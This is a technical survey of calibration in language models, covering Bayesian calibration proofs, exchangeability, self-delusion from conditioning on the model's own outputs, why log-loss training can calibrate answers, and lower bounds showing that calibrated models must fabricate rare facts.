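A Bayesian predictor has a guarantee of calibration, and the proof takes one line. Let *X* be everything the predictor has seen, *A* an event, and *Q* the probability P(*A* | *X*) that it gives to the event. By the law of total expectation, which says that an average of conditional averages is the overall average,

$$P(A \mid Q = q) = E\big[P(A \mid X) \,\big|\, Q = q\big] = E\big[Q \mid Q = q\big] = q$$

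Events given probability *q* therefore happen a fraction *q* of the time. In the coin records, for example, heads followed in 68% of the cases where the forecast was 0.68. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) contains a version of the proof and points out that the average is over both the data and the unknown parameters, with the parameters drawn from the prior. So the predictor is calibrated if its own assumptions describe how cases arise.

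Forecasts can be calibrated on average and still be far off in a particular case. For example, suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Before the first toss, a forecaster gives each of the next 1,000 tosses a 50% chance of heads. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated when averaged over the two possible coins, but the actual share of heads will be either 0% or 100%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated in the long run, but one who doesn't get that feedback expects this only under further conditions. A language model answering a list of questions usually gets no feedback. If hundreds of its answers depend on the accuracy of one much-copied reference book, they may well be right or wrong together.

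Dawid proved the version of the theorem with feedback, and considered it awkward for Bayesians. Coherent forecasters must give probability one to their own long-run calibration, so they can't take a bad record as evidence that they are miscalibrated. The theorem applies under the forecaster's own probability distribution. Oakes (1985) showed that, for any forecasting system, the data could come from another distribution under which its forecasts are miscalibrated.

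The choice of questions can break the guarantee even when the prior is right. Under Dawid's theorem, an examiner can choose which forecasts to check using anything the forecaster already knew, but the choice can't depend on the outcome. Someone who checks only the days that turned out dry can make even a well-calibrated rain forecaster look bad. Filtering the TruthfulQA questions against GPT-3 had a similar effect, so miscalibration on the filtered questions would be weak evidence about that model's calibration in general. Users' choice of questions can also depend on things the model doesn't know. If people mostly look up a birthday when they have seen two sources disagree, those dates are less certain than the typical date in the corpus.

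A wrong prior has a similar effect. In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) show that the derivation needs the same prior for generating the cases and making the inferences. Suppose that 90% of the coins in the bag are 20% coins, but the predictor's prior is still an even split. After one head, it gives another head a 68% probability, but another head follows 38% of the time.

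More data can fix this. If ten tosses produce two heads, both priors give an 80% coin a probability of less than one in 4,000. The prior similarly matters little for a fact that appears in thousands of documents, if the documents are reasonably accurate and independent. But it still determines much of the answer for a fact mentioned once or never. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter standard when nobody knows the right prior, which is that error rates should hold for every possible true value, not just on average over them.

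### Imagined data and two kinds of uncertainty

The coin predictor has explicit hypotheses, but a neural network only outputs one distribution after another. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed when such predictions are equivalent to having hypotheses. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on its order. With the bag of coins, all three orders of two heads and one tail have probability 0.08. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws. It is as if someone had first picked a hidden θ from a prior and then drawn every observation independently from the same distribution given θ. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) use this to argue that a sequence model can make inferences about hidden quantities without representing them, because uncertainty about θ is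 just uncertainty about future observations.

Patients in a clinical trial should be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, unlike the order of words in ordinary prose. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses such a trial to explain a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Suppose that results are in for 50 of 100 patients, and a language model generates the other 50. The generated results contain no new information, so the model's prediction for the next real patient should stay the same when averaged over many generated sets.

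The coins satisfy this condition. After one head the forecast is 0.68. If the predictor samples another toss from this forecast, it will be heads with probability 0.68, raising the forecast to about 0.765, or tails with probability 0.32, lowering it to 0.5. The weighted average of the two new forecasts is again 0.68. Falck and colleagues call a violation an "introspective hallucination", because the model's prediction shifts systematically when it is given its own samples. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the same property for repeated answers to one question. A later section covers tests of this property on real models.

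A model can have the martingale property and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who always says 50%, whatever happens, has it. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes a related point about statisticians who generate imagined data to measure their uncertainty. Their results can settle on a narrow range that is miscalibrated for the real population. In the paper's simplest example, assuming the wrong variance is enough to cause this.

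Imagined sequences can separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that would remain. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, compare a fair coin with one whose first toss settles all the others, like a coin with either two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both, so that number alone can't distinguish them. But the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other. The difference matters to anyone choosing which coin to investigate, because tossing the fair coin gives no information about later tosses.

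A single next-token probability has the same limitation. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, give the example of a request to say something about digit 5641 of π. A model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because there are many other things to say about it. They propose training on pairs of independent answers to the same question and letting the model see the first while it predicts the second. Seeing one answer helps only if the model didn't already know the distribution of answers. For an answer *y*, they measure this by

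$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[\,p(y \text{ again} \mid y) - p(y)\,\bigr]$$

The variance of a coin's true chance of heads equals the probability of heads on the first flip times how much seeing heads raises the probability of heads on the next flip. This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for a fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For a coin drawn from a bag in which half the coins land heads 20% of the time and half 80%, it is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. Johnson and colleagues proved that this calculation works for any model calibrated on pairs.

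However, this is still a distribution over answers. In the example of the town whose founding year is wrong in 60% of documents, a model that has learned the 60–40 split predicts one document's year no better after seeing another's, so *V* is zero and the model's uncertainty counts as irreducible. Settling the year would take something like a visit to the archive, rather than more documents of the same kind. Johnson and colleagues' method can detect answers that the source would never give, so it would not detect 1874, which the source does give.

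### Self-delusion

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) reports a small experiment that trained a model on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and some whose answer changed at random each time. When the prompt included an answer to a fixed question, the model shifted towards that answer, whether or not it was correct. It ignored answers supplied for the random questions. Both reactions make sense when the text comes from other people, since an answer from someone who may know is evidence. But a model that generates text also reads its own answers, and next-token training doesn't train it to treat them differently.

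*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls the resulting error self-delusion. Suppose that half of the writers who state a certain person's birthday know it and the other half guess at random. A reader who finds "14 March" in one of their texts should give it a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/365, or about 50%, of being correct. Now suppose that a model has learned how reliable such writers are but has no information about this birthday. It draws one of the 365 dates at random and writes "14 March". That date has a 1/365 chance of being correct, or about 0.3%, but once it is in the context, the model predicts later text as if the chance were about 50%.

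The error can grow quickly if the model then writes a second text as though by another independent author. It repeats the date about 25% of the time. When it does, the implied probability that the date is right jumps to 99.7%, because two independent authors who agree on a birthday almost certainly both know it, but the real chance is still 0.3%. The martingale property doesn't prevent this. The model's probability for 14 March stays at 1/365 when averaged over all the dates it could have drawn, but any one conversation contains only one draw.

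The model's predictions are correct as predictions of text. Documents that say "14 March" do continue the way it predicts, and a collection of documents it generated could be statistically indistinguishable from the originals. But half of the original writers had learned the date from the world, which the model could not do. Its documents are therefore worthless as evidence of the date, even though the same words in the originals are good evidence.

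The correction is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions rather than observations. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a lawn sprinkler. If you find it running, that tells you something about the season, but if you turn it on yourself, it doesn't. Researchers write *do*(*x*) for an action of this kind. Let θ be what an informed author knows, $x_1$ the user's prompt, $x_2$ the model's output and $x_3$ the user's reply. A model that treats all three as observations uses

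$$p(\theta \mid x_1, x_2, x_3) \propto p(\theta)\, p(x_1 \mid \theta)\, p(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)\, p(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

whereas the corrected version drops the factor for its own output:

$$p(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto p(\theta)\, p(x_1 \mid \theta)\, p(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

In the birthday example, the probability of 14 March then stays at 1/365 no matter how often the model repeats that date. The user's reply still counts as evidence, so a correction such as "No, it's in June" has its full effect.

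Ortega and colleagues simulated the difference with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The model imitated an expert who usually chose the best machine, but it started with no information about which one that was. When it treated its own past choices as the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. With the correction, it moved to the best machine in all three. These runs only illustrate the mechanism, which doesn't depend on how many there were.

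Applying the correction to a language model is harder because one has to know which tokens the model produced and what hidden knowledge the human writers relied on. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method in which the model writes its own token and an expert then reveals what they would have written there. Recorded text can't replace the expert, because it doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after the model's choice. They also warn that if model-written text enters later training data, retraining on it will only confirm the earlier errors.

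Sometimes no correction is needed. Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something the author knew that influenced both the words already written and the words or facts still to come. If the prompt includes the person's birth certificate, everything relevant is visible, and writing the date adds no false evidence. Even when something is hidden, the error is small if the rest of the context nearly determines it. In fiction, the novelist determines a character's birthday by choosing it. Ortega and colleagues note that when the action comes first and fixes the hidden fact, conditioning on the action is correct.

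## Theory: why training on text can calibrate answers

The Bayesian guarantee of calibration applies to an ideal predictor with the right prior, and no real network is known to be one. But a predictor can be calibrated and still be far from ideal, like a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. So training might produce calibration long before it produces the best possible predictions. The main argument that it does so starts from how much loss a miscalibrated model could easily avoid.

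### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions, and 600 of the answers are right. Its average log loss on whether an answer is right is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204, or about 0.696. If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on every question, the loss would fall to 0.673, even with no new information about any of the questions.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that yes-or-no forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing some probabilities with others, such as "say 60% instead of 70%", would lower a strictly proper loss. If events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, replacing 70% with another number can only raise the loss. If they happen at some other rate, replacing 70% with that rate lowers the loss.

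The same paper measures how the two quantities are related. Let ε be a smoothed version of calibration error, and let G be the most that a gradual adjustment of the forecasts could take off the log loss. Then

$$2\varepsilon^2 \le G \le 4\varepsilon$$

In the example, ε is 0.1 and G is 0.023, just above the lower limit of 0.02. If the model were 61% confident instead of 70%, correcting it would reduce the loss by only about 0.0002. The incentive to remove small errors is therefore very weak, so the argument rules out large miscalibration much better than small miscalibration.

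It also fails for models that can't make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half of the cases are negative, with a measurement spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with a measurement spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, positive and negative cases are equally common, so the right forecast is 50%. But the best-fitting curve rises from roughly 20% to 80% over that range, because it has to be low on the left and high on the right. Replacing those forecasts with 50% would lower the loss, but no S-shaped curve has a flat section in the middle. Minimising a proper loss leads to calibration only if the model can represent the correction and training can find it.

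### Grouping answers by meaning

A forecaster can announce a different number, but a language model's confidence in an answer is spread over all the ways of wording it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a function, *B*, that assigns every possible reply to a group. For answer calibration, *B* groups replies by meaning. The model's confidence, *v*, is the total probability of the replies in the most probable group.

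To change its confidence, one multiplies the probability of every reply *z* in the top group by the same factor and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p'(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\tau(v)}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ is in the top group for question } x \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here τ is a rule that gives an adjustment between −1 and 1 for each level of confidence. An adjustment of −0.44 multiplies the top group's probabilities by 0.643, which reduces 70% to 60% after rescaling. The relative probabilities of different wordings within the group stay the same, so the log loss on the full text of the answers falls by 0.023, as in the simple example.

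Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no rule τ lowers its expected log loss. The reason is a short calculation. Suppose that one applies an adjustment of size *t* to all questions with confidence *v*, and that the reference answer is in the top group for a fraction *a* of them. The average loss on those questions changes by

$$\ln\left(1 - v + v e^{t}\right) - a t$$

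At *t* = 0, the slope of this expression is *v* − *a*, which is confidence minus accuracy. In the example, the slope is 0.1, so a small downward adjustment lowers the loss. If the slope is zero, no adjustment lowers the loss, because the expression is convex in *t* (its graph curves upwards everywhere).

This step of the argument has a complete proof, which holds for any way of grouping replies, such as by their final answer, their language or whether their length is a prime number. So the equivalence alone gives no reason to expect calibration on meanings in particular. Whether to expect it depends on which corrections a language model can easily make.

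### Making the correction one token at a time

The adjustment applies to whole replies, but a language model produces only next-token probabilities. It has to start changing them at the first token, before the reply has any definite meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that the new next-token probabilities have a simple form:

$$p'(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token}) \times \left[\,1 + \left(e^{\tau(v)} - 1\right) g\,\right]$$

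where *g* is the probability that the model's reply will end up in the top group if that token comes next.

For example, suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" with a total probability of 0.7. We want to reduce this to 0.6.

| First token | Probability | Chance that the reply will mean Canberra (*g*) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
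| "It" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.732 | 0.390 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.267 |

If the reply begins with "It", applying the same formula to the later tokens lowers the chance of Canberra from 0.75 to 0.66. The total probability of Canberra is then 0.343 + 0.390 × 0.66, or 0.60.

Besides the original probabilities, the correction uses only *v* and *g*, which both concern the model's own replies. To make it, a model must be able to predict, before and during its reply, how likely it is to end up saying that Canberra is the capital, but it does not need to have learned that this is true. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, given those predictions, a very small circuit added to the model can compute the corrected probabilities. Their result shows that a network can represent the correction, but leaves open whether training would produce it.

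### Whether training finds the correction

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining step is an assumption. They assume that no easily learned adjustment could lower a base model's loss by much. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that the model predicts as well as possible, but nobody has proved it for the networks and training methods that developers use.

Błasiok and colleagues give informal reasons to believe that no simple adjustment of a leading model's outputs would noticeably reduce its loss. A network can represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers. If the adjustment would noticeably reduce the loss, the model's developers would probably have gained by adding layers and training further, and gradient descent may well find the adjustment without them. This reasoning applies to loss on new data. The overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues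 studied had nearly memorised their training examples, so their low training loss was weak evidence of low loss on new images. Large language models often see each text only about once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial proof. Multicalibration means calibration within many groups of cases as well as overall. Here the groups are all those that a network with *k* nodes could pick out. If such a network can detect miscalibration in a larger one, joining the two gives a slightly bigger network with a lower loss. The proof uses squared loss, which can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of size increases can each lower it substantially. At all other sizes, the network with the lowest loss must already be close to multicalibrated.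 With *k* = 1,000 and a tolerated error of 0.1, there are at most 100,200 exceptional sizes, about 0.1% of the sizes up to 100 million. The theorem concerns the best network of each size and, as the paper notes, doesn't cover gradient descent or the amount of data needed.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends this kind of argument to text-generating recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a memory. Suppose a small network could distinguish the model's next *k* tokens from those of real documents with an average advantage of *a*. One could then use it to build a somewhat larger model whose loss per token is lower by at least *a*²/4*k*. So if a modest increase in size no longer lowers the minimum loss by much, no small network can distinguish the two. One such test could check whether replies fall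 into the top group as often as real answers do, if a small network could carry it out.

This guarantee is limited for questions because the advantage is an average over all positions in a text. If questions on which the model is overconfident by ten points occur at one position in 1,000, correcting them gives an advantage of only 0.0001, and the required model size grows with the fourth power of the precision. The proof also assumes exact minimisation and allows the network to run for a time exponential in *k*. Cao and Vempala show why so much time may be needed, using texts that state a large number and then its prime factors. A small network can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is believed to be infeasible when the number is large enough.

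Evidence also suggests that training misses some corrections. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average loss on text that it generates itself. The two are equal in a calibrated model. They tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that entropy rose above the loss as the generated text grew longer. For stories and encyclopedia articles, larger models were almost as badly miscalibrated as smaller ones. At the rate of improvement they describe as typical, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same rise in entropy in GPT-2, along with a correction that doesn't raise the loss.

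The slope argument applies here too. If one raises the probability of each whole text to a power β and rescales, the slope of the loss at β = 1 is loss minus entropy. Entropy was too high, so a slightly larger β would have reduced the loss. Training had not found this improvement, probably because rescaling involves a sum over all possible texts, which is hard to compute. Lowering the ordinary temperature is easy because it changes each token's distribution separately, but it raises the loss. Cao and colleagues proved that an efficient correction exists if something can predict the entropy of each token's possible continuations, but they consider it impractical. As with the condition on *g*, the model would have to predict features of text it has not yet written. That seems easy for a short answer to a trivia question but may not be for a long story.

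### Three predictions

Combining these steps, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a model trained with log loss will be calibrated on its answers if it can easily predict the distribution of those answers from the question alone. They propose testing whether it can by training a small add-on to output that distribution directly, leaving the model's original weights unchanged. If the conjecture is right, researchers can use this test to predict whether a model will be calibrated on a set of questions without knowing the correct answers.

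The first prediction is that base models should be calibrated when they answer straight away. Whether they reply in a word or a sentence should make little difference, since the wording doesn't affect which answer they are likely to give. The theory doesn't require a capable model either. A weak model that gets 30% of the questions right can be calibrated if its confidence is also about 30%.

Reinforcement learning, however, can break calibration. Suppose that a model earns one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise, and that its best answer to a certain type of question is right 60% of the time. Under log loss, it should give that answer a probability of 0.6. To earn the most points, it should give the answer every time, which means giving it a probability of 1. Preference training that doesn't use a proper loss also lacks the link between loss and calibration. Models trained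 in these ways may still be calibrated, but the theory no longer gives a reason to expect it. The theory still applies to instruction tuning on example responses, which uses log loss.

Calibration can also fail when a model, even a base model, reasons at length before answering. Suppose that 70% of a model's attempts at an arithmetic problem end in 42, and that answers with this level of agreement are right 95% of the time. Raising the probability of 42 would lower the loss. But to do this from the first token, the model would have to predict which opening steps lead to 42, and it may be unable to do that without working through the problem. This explanation for calibration therefore fails in the very cases where reasoning is useful, when the model can't produce the answer immediately. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, covered in a later section, largely agree with all three predictions.

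### A single threshold

Kalai and colleagues use a simpler version of the argument that doesn't involve meanings. They divide all plausible texts into those to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold and the rest. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible erroneous texts. Let *T* be the set above it, let $\hat p(T)$ be the share of the model's output that falls in *T*, and let $p(T)$ be the share of the training source that does. Their measure of miscalibration is the difference

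$$\delta = \left|\,\hat p(T) - p(T)\,\right|$$

Multiplying the model's probabilities for everything in *T* by *s*, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to 1, changes the loss by $\ln(1 - \hat p(T) + s\,\hat p(T)) - p(T)\ln s$. The slope at *s* = 1 is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, so δ is the steepness of the loss at that point. If 80% of the model's output is in *T*, compared with 75% of the source, then δ is 0.05 and an *s* slightly below 1 would lower the loss. Any family of models that can approximate this adjustment should therefore end training with a small δ. In a version with prompts, the same *s* applies to every prompt.

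A small δ is a very weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues compare it to requiring only that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the overall frequency of rain, or that the two match on days with forecasts above one chosen level. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability satisfies the condition perfectly despite having learned nothing. No text's probability then exceeds the threshold, so *T* is empty and both shares are zero. The condition compares the model with its source at only one threshold, so it doesn't establish that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. This weakness helps in proofs that calibrated models must fabricate, because the proofs then apply to more models.

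### Calibrated to which answers?

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers only a model's top answer. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2, the theory applies only to the 0.7. Calibrating every probability at once would require a rule with a separate adjustment for each possible combination of probabilities, and they argue that there are too many such rules for training to learn.

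Log loss also rewards calibration on each subject separately. Suppose a model is 70% confident in every answer on an equal mix of geography and medical questions, and gets 80% of the geography questions and 60% of the medical questions right. It is calibrated on the mixture but miscalibrated on each subject. Using 80% for geography and 60% for medicine would lower its average loss from 0.611 to 0.587, so a model that can easily tell the subjects apart should learn a different confidence for each. Nakkiran and colleagues use this reasoning to explain how a model trained on a broad mixture of text could be calibrated on several distinct tests at once. The reasoning doesn't apply to groups of questions that the model can't distinguish.

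Finally, "right" in this theory means that the model's answer matches a reference answer drawn from the same distribution as the training text. In the example of the town that 60% of documents wrongly say was founded in 1874, a model that gives that year a probability of 0.6 is already calibrated by this definition. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't expect their theory to apply to TruthfulQA, whose answer key often contradicts what people write. Answer calibration is factual calibration only when the reference answers are true, and training on text gives a reason to expect answer calibration only when the answers in that text follow the same pattern as the reference answers.

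## Proofs that rare facts force fabrication

Training on text pushes a model to generate statements about as often as its source does. But some true statements in the source will be missing from the training data. The model therefore has to assign probability to statements it has never seen, with no way to identify which are true. Kalai and Vempala used this to prove a lower bound on how often a calibrated model fabricates. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training data is true, and it depends mainly on how many facts appear there exactly once.

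### Estimating what the data lack

Suppose someone draws ten statements about people's birthdays at random from a large source. Three concern Ana, two Ben, two Chen, and one each Dita, Emil and Farah. The probability that the next statement will concern somebody new is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 using an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates it from the sample by dividing the number of people who appear exactly once by the number of statements. Here it is three in ten, or 30%.

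We can see why this works by setting aside each statement in turn and looking for the same person in the other nine. Dita, Emil and Farah each appear only once, so three of the ten statements would have been new to someone who had read only the other nine. The order of the draws is arbitrary, so 30% is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a tenth statement is new after nine others. The chance that an eleventh statement is new after ten others is slightly lower, by at most 1/*n* on average for a sample of *n*.

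The singleton rate is this estimate applied to training data. Its denominator is the number of training examples, not the number of different facts. In the example, half of the six people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 30%.

An estimate from ten statements is very rough. Kalai and colleagues use a bound from earlier work: with 99% probability, an estimate from $n$ independent draws is within $1/n + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(400)/n}$ of the missing mass. For ten draws that margin is nearly 2, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. For a million draws it is about 0.006. The bound holds for any distribution of facts.

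Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why even a corpus the size of the web may contain many singletons. First, when a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Second, a lot of public text, such as the notes of town meetings, records unremarkable details that nobody repeats.

### Kalai and Vempala's model

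The formal model makes several assumptions that should help the learner. Each document contains at most one fact, all the documents are true, and the world doesn't change. The language model also writes documents without prompts, so a misleading question can't cause an error.

Two further assumptions concern the facts. First, false statements must vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for lunches. Alexa Wilkins ate one thing in one place last Tuesday, but she could have eaten thousands of things in thousands of places. Second, given the training data, every statement absent from them must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity. Under this assumption, knowing what other people ate for lunch doesn't help predict what she ate.

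They then define generative calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every probability *z*, the statements it generates with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in the source. Suppose that three true statements have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the source, and a false one has a probability of 0. A model that generates the first two with probability 0.4 each and the other two with probability 0.1 each is perfectly calibrated, because 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.4, and 0.2 and 0 average 0.1, but it states the falsehood 10% of the time.

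The model's 0.4 for the first statement means that 40% of its outputs are that statement, not that it is 40% confident the statement is true.

Most models are not perfectly calibrated. To measure how far a model is from calibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements that it generates with similar probabilities and average the source's probabilities within each group. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and this averaged source, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of statements.

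### The lower bound and its proof

Suppose that the missing mass is 20%. The proof then has four steps.

1. The source gives 20% of its probability to true statements that the training data lack.
2. Averaging within groups could shift some of that 20% onto statements that the data do contain. The shift is negligible, because regularity spreads the expected 20% evenly over an enormous number of unseen statements, and the seen ones are few in comparison.
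3. A perfectly calibrated model matches the averaged source, so about 20% of its output consists of statements absent from its training data. Miscalibration of 0.05 could reduce this to 15%, but no further.
4. Nothing in the data distinguishes the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods. If there are a million falsehoods for every truth, the model will on average hit a truth about once in a million attempts, however it distributes its probability.

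Nearly all of the 20% is therefore false. Replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate, which one can count, gives a bound that holds with 99% probability:

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The last term allows for sampling error in a training set of *n* documents. If half of all posts about lunches are singletons, a calibrated model should fabricate in about half of the lunch posts it writes. The bound also applies to each type of fact separately, so a model can have a high fabrication rate for lunches and a low one for capitals.

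The third term is negligible for lunches but large for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, which makes the term 300/364, or about 0.82, so the bound is below zero unless the singleton rate is extremely high. At this level of confidence, the first theorem therefore doesn't cover the theory's best-known example. The later version, discussed below, fixes this problem.

Kalai and Vempala show that a much higher bound can't be proved in general, because calibration alone does not force a model to fabricate more often than the singleton rate. They describe an algorithm that would be a terrible language model, since it ignores how often each fact occurs, but that is almost perfectly calibrated with high probability. It memorises the training facts and counts the singletons. If the singleton rate is 20%, it picks a known fact at random 80% of the time and an unseen statement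 at random the other 20%, so its fabrication rate can't exceed 20%.

### Using a generator as a classifier

The sequel by Kalai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reaches a similar result by a different route that also covers other errors. It starts from a test called "Is it valid?", in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the source and half are erroneous texts drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can be used to classify these texts, by accepting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible erroneous texts, and rejecting it otherwise.

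Their Theorem 1 relates the model's errors in writing to its errors on this test:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. The last term, δ, is the previous section's single-threshold measure of miscalibration, which training on log loss tends to keep small.

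Suppose a source produces ten true statements, each with probability 0.1, and never produces any of 1,000 plausible falsehoods. A model has learned seven of the truths and gives each a probability of 0.1. It spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other 1,003 statements, which puts each of them below the threshold of 0.001. On the test it wrongly rejects three of the ten truths, which make up 15% of the test items, and makes no other mistakes. It gives the seven truths the same total probability as the source does, so δ is zero. The theorem implies an error rate of at least 0.30 − 0.01, or 29%. The actual rate is 29.9%.

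The proof treats the two kinds of test failure separately. The first is an erroneous text to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. The model generates such a text at least twice as often as the text contributes to mistakes on the test, because the test draws each error with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|). The second is a valid text below the threshold. If 30% of the source lies below the threshold, a model with a small δ also generates about 30% of its output there. Valid texts can account for very little of that output, since there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be errors.

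In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) raised the obvious objection that a model could avoid fabricating by always saying "I don't know". The theorem still holds because of δ. If only 10% of the source consists of abstentions, a model that always abstains has a δ of 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound. A model that recites random training documents also makes no errors, but its δ is about 0.2 if the missing mass is 20%. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, both models avoid errors only by failing to match the distribution of text.

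### Questions and abstention

Theorem 2 extends this result to prompts. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt. Theorem 3 applies the result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others. The source gives either that answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. Each question has a fixed probability that the source abstains.

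A question is now a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the *N* training examples. Writing *sr* for the singleton rate and |*E*| for the number of wrong answers per question (the same for every question here), any training algorithm satisfies, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The proof relies on what Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick". Training can't depend on an answer that is missing from the data, so one can imagine that the answer is drawn at random after training has finished. If the question is a stranger's birthday, half of the test items on it contain the true date and half contain a random wrong one. When the true date is drawn last, each kind of item is equally likely to show any of the 365 dates, so the classifier accepts both equally often. Its expected error rate is therefore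 one half, whatever rule it follows. Theorem 1 doubles this rate, which recovers the entire missing mass.

There is again a matching algorithm. It memorises the answers in the data, abstains exactly as often as the source does on each question, and otherwise picks a random answer when it has none stored. It has a δ of zero and, with at least 99% probability, an error rate of at most

$$sr - \frac{sr}{|E| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

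The following figures are for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration.

| Training examples | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (below zero) | 33% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The two bounds nearly meet with 100 million examples. With 10,000, the lower bound gives no information because the proof includes a large allowance for sampling error, not because a model trained on so few birthdays would be less likely to fabricate them.

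These percentages apply when users ask each question as often as it occurs in the training source. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates otherwise. But whether the rate rises or falls should depend on what users ask. They will see few errors if they mostly ask about Einstein's birthday, and many if they look up distant relatives.

The theorem also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers, who did so when they didn't know the answer themselves. But the model needs to abstain when the answer is missing from its training data.

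### Capitals, sums and invented citations

The bounds apply only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which may never have appeared in any document but which a model can get right if it has learned how to compare numbers. There is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the same distinction with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would always make errors, however advanced it was.

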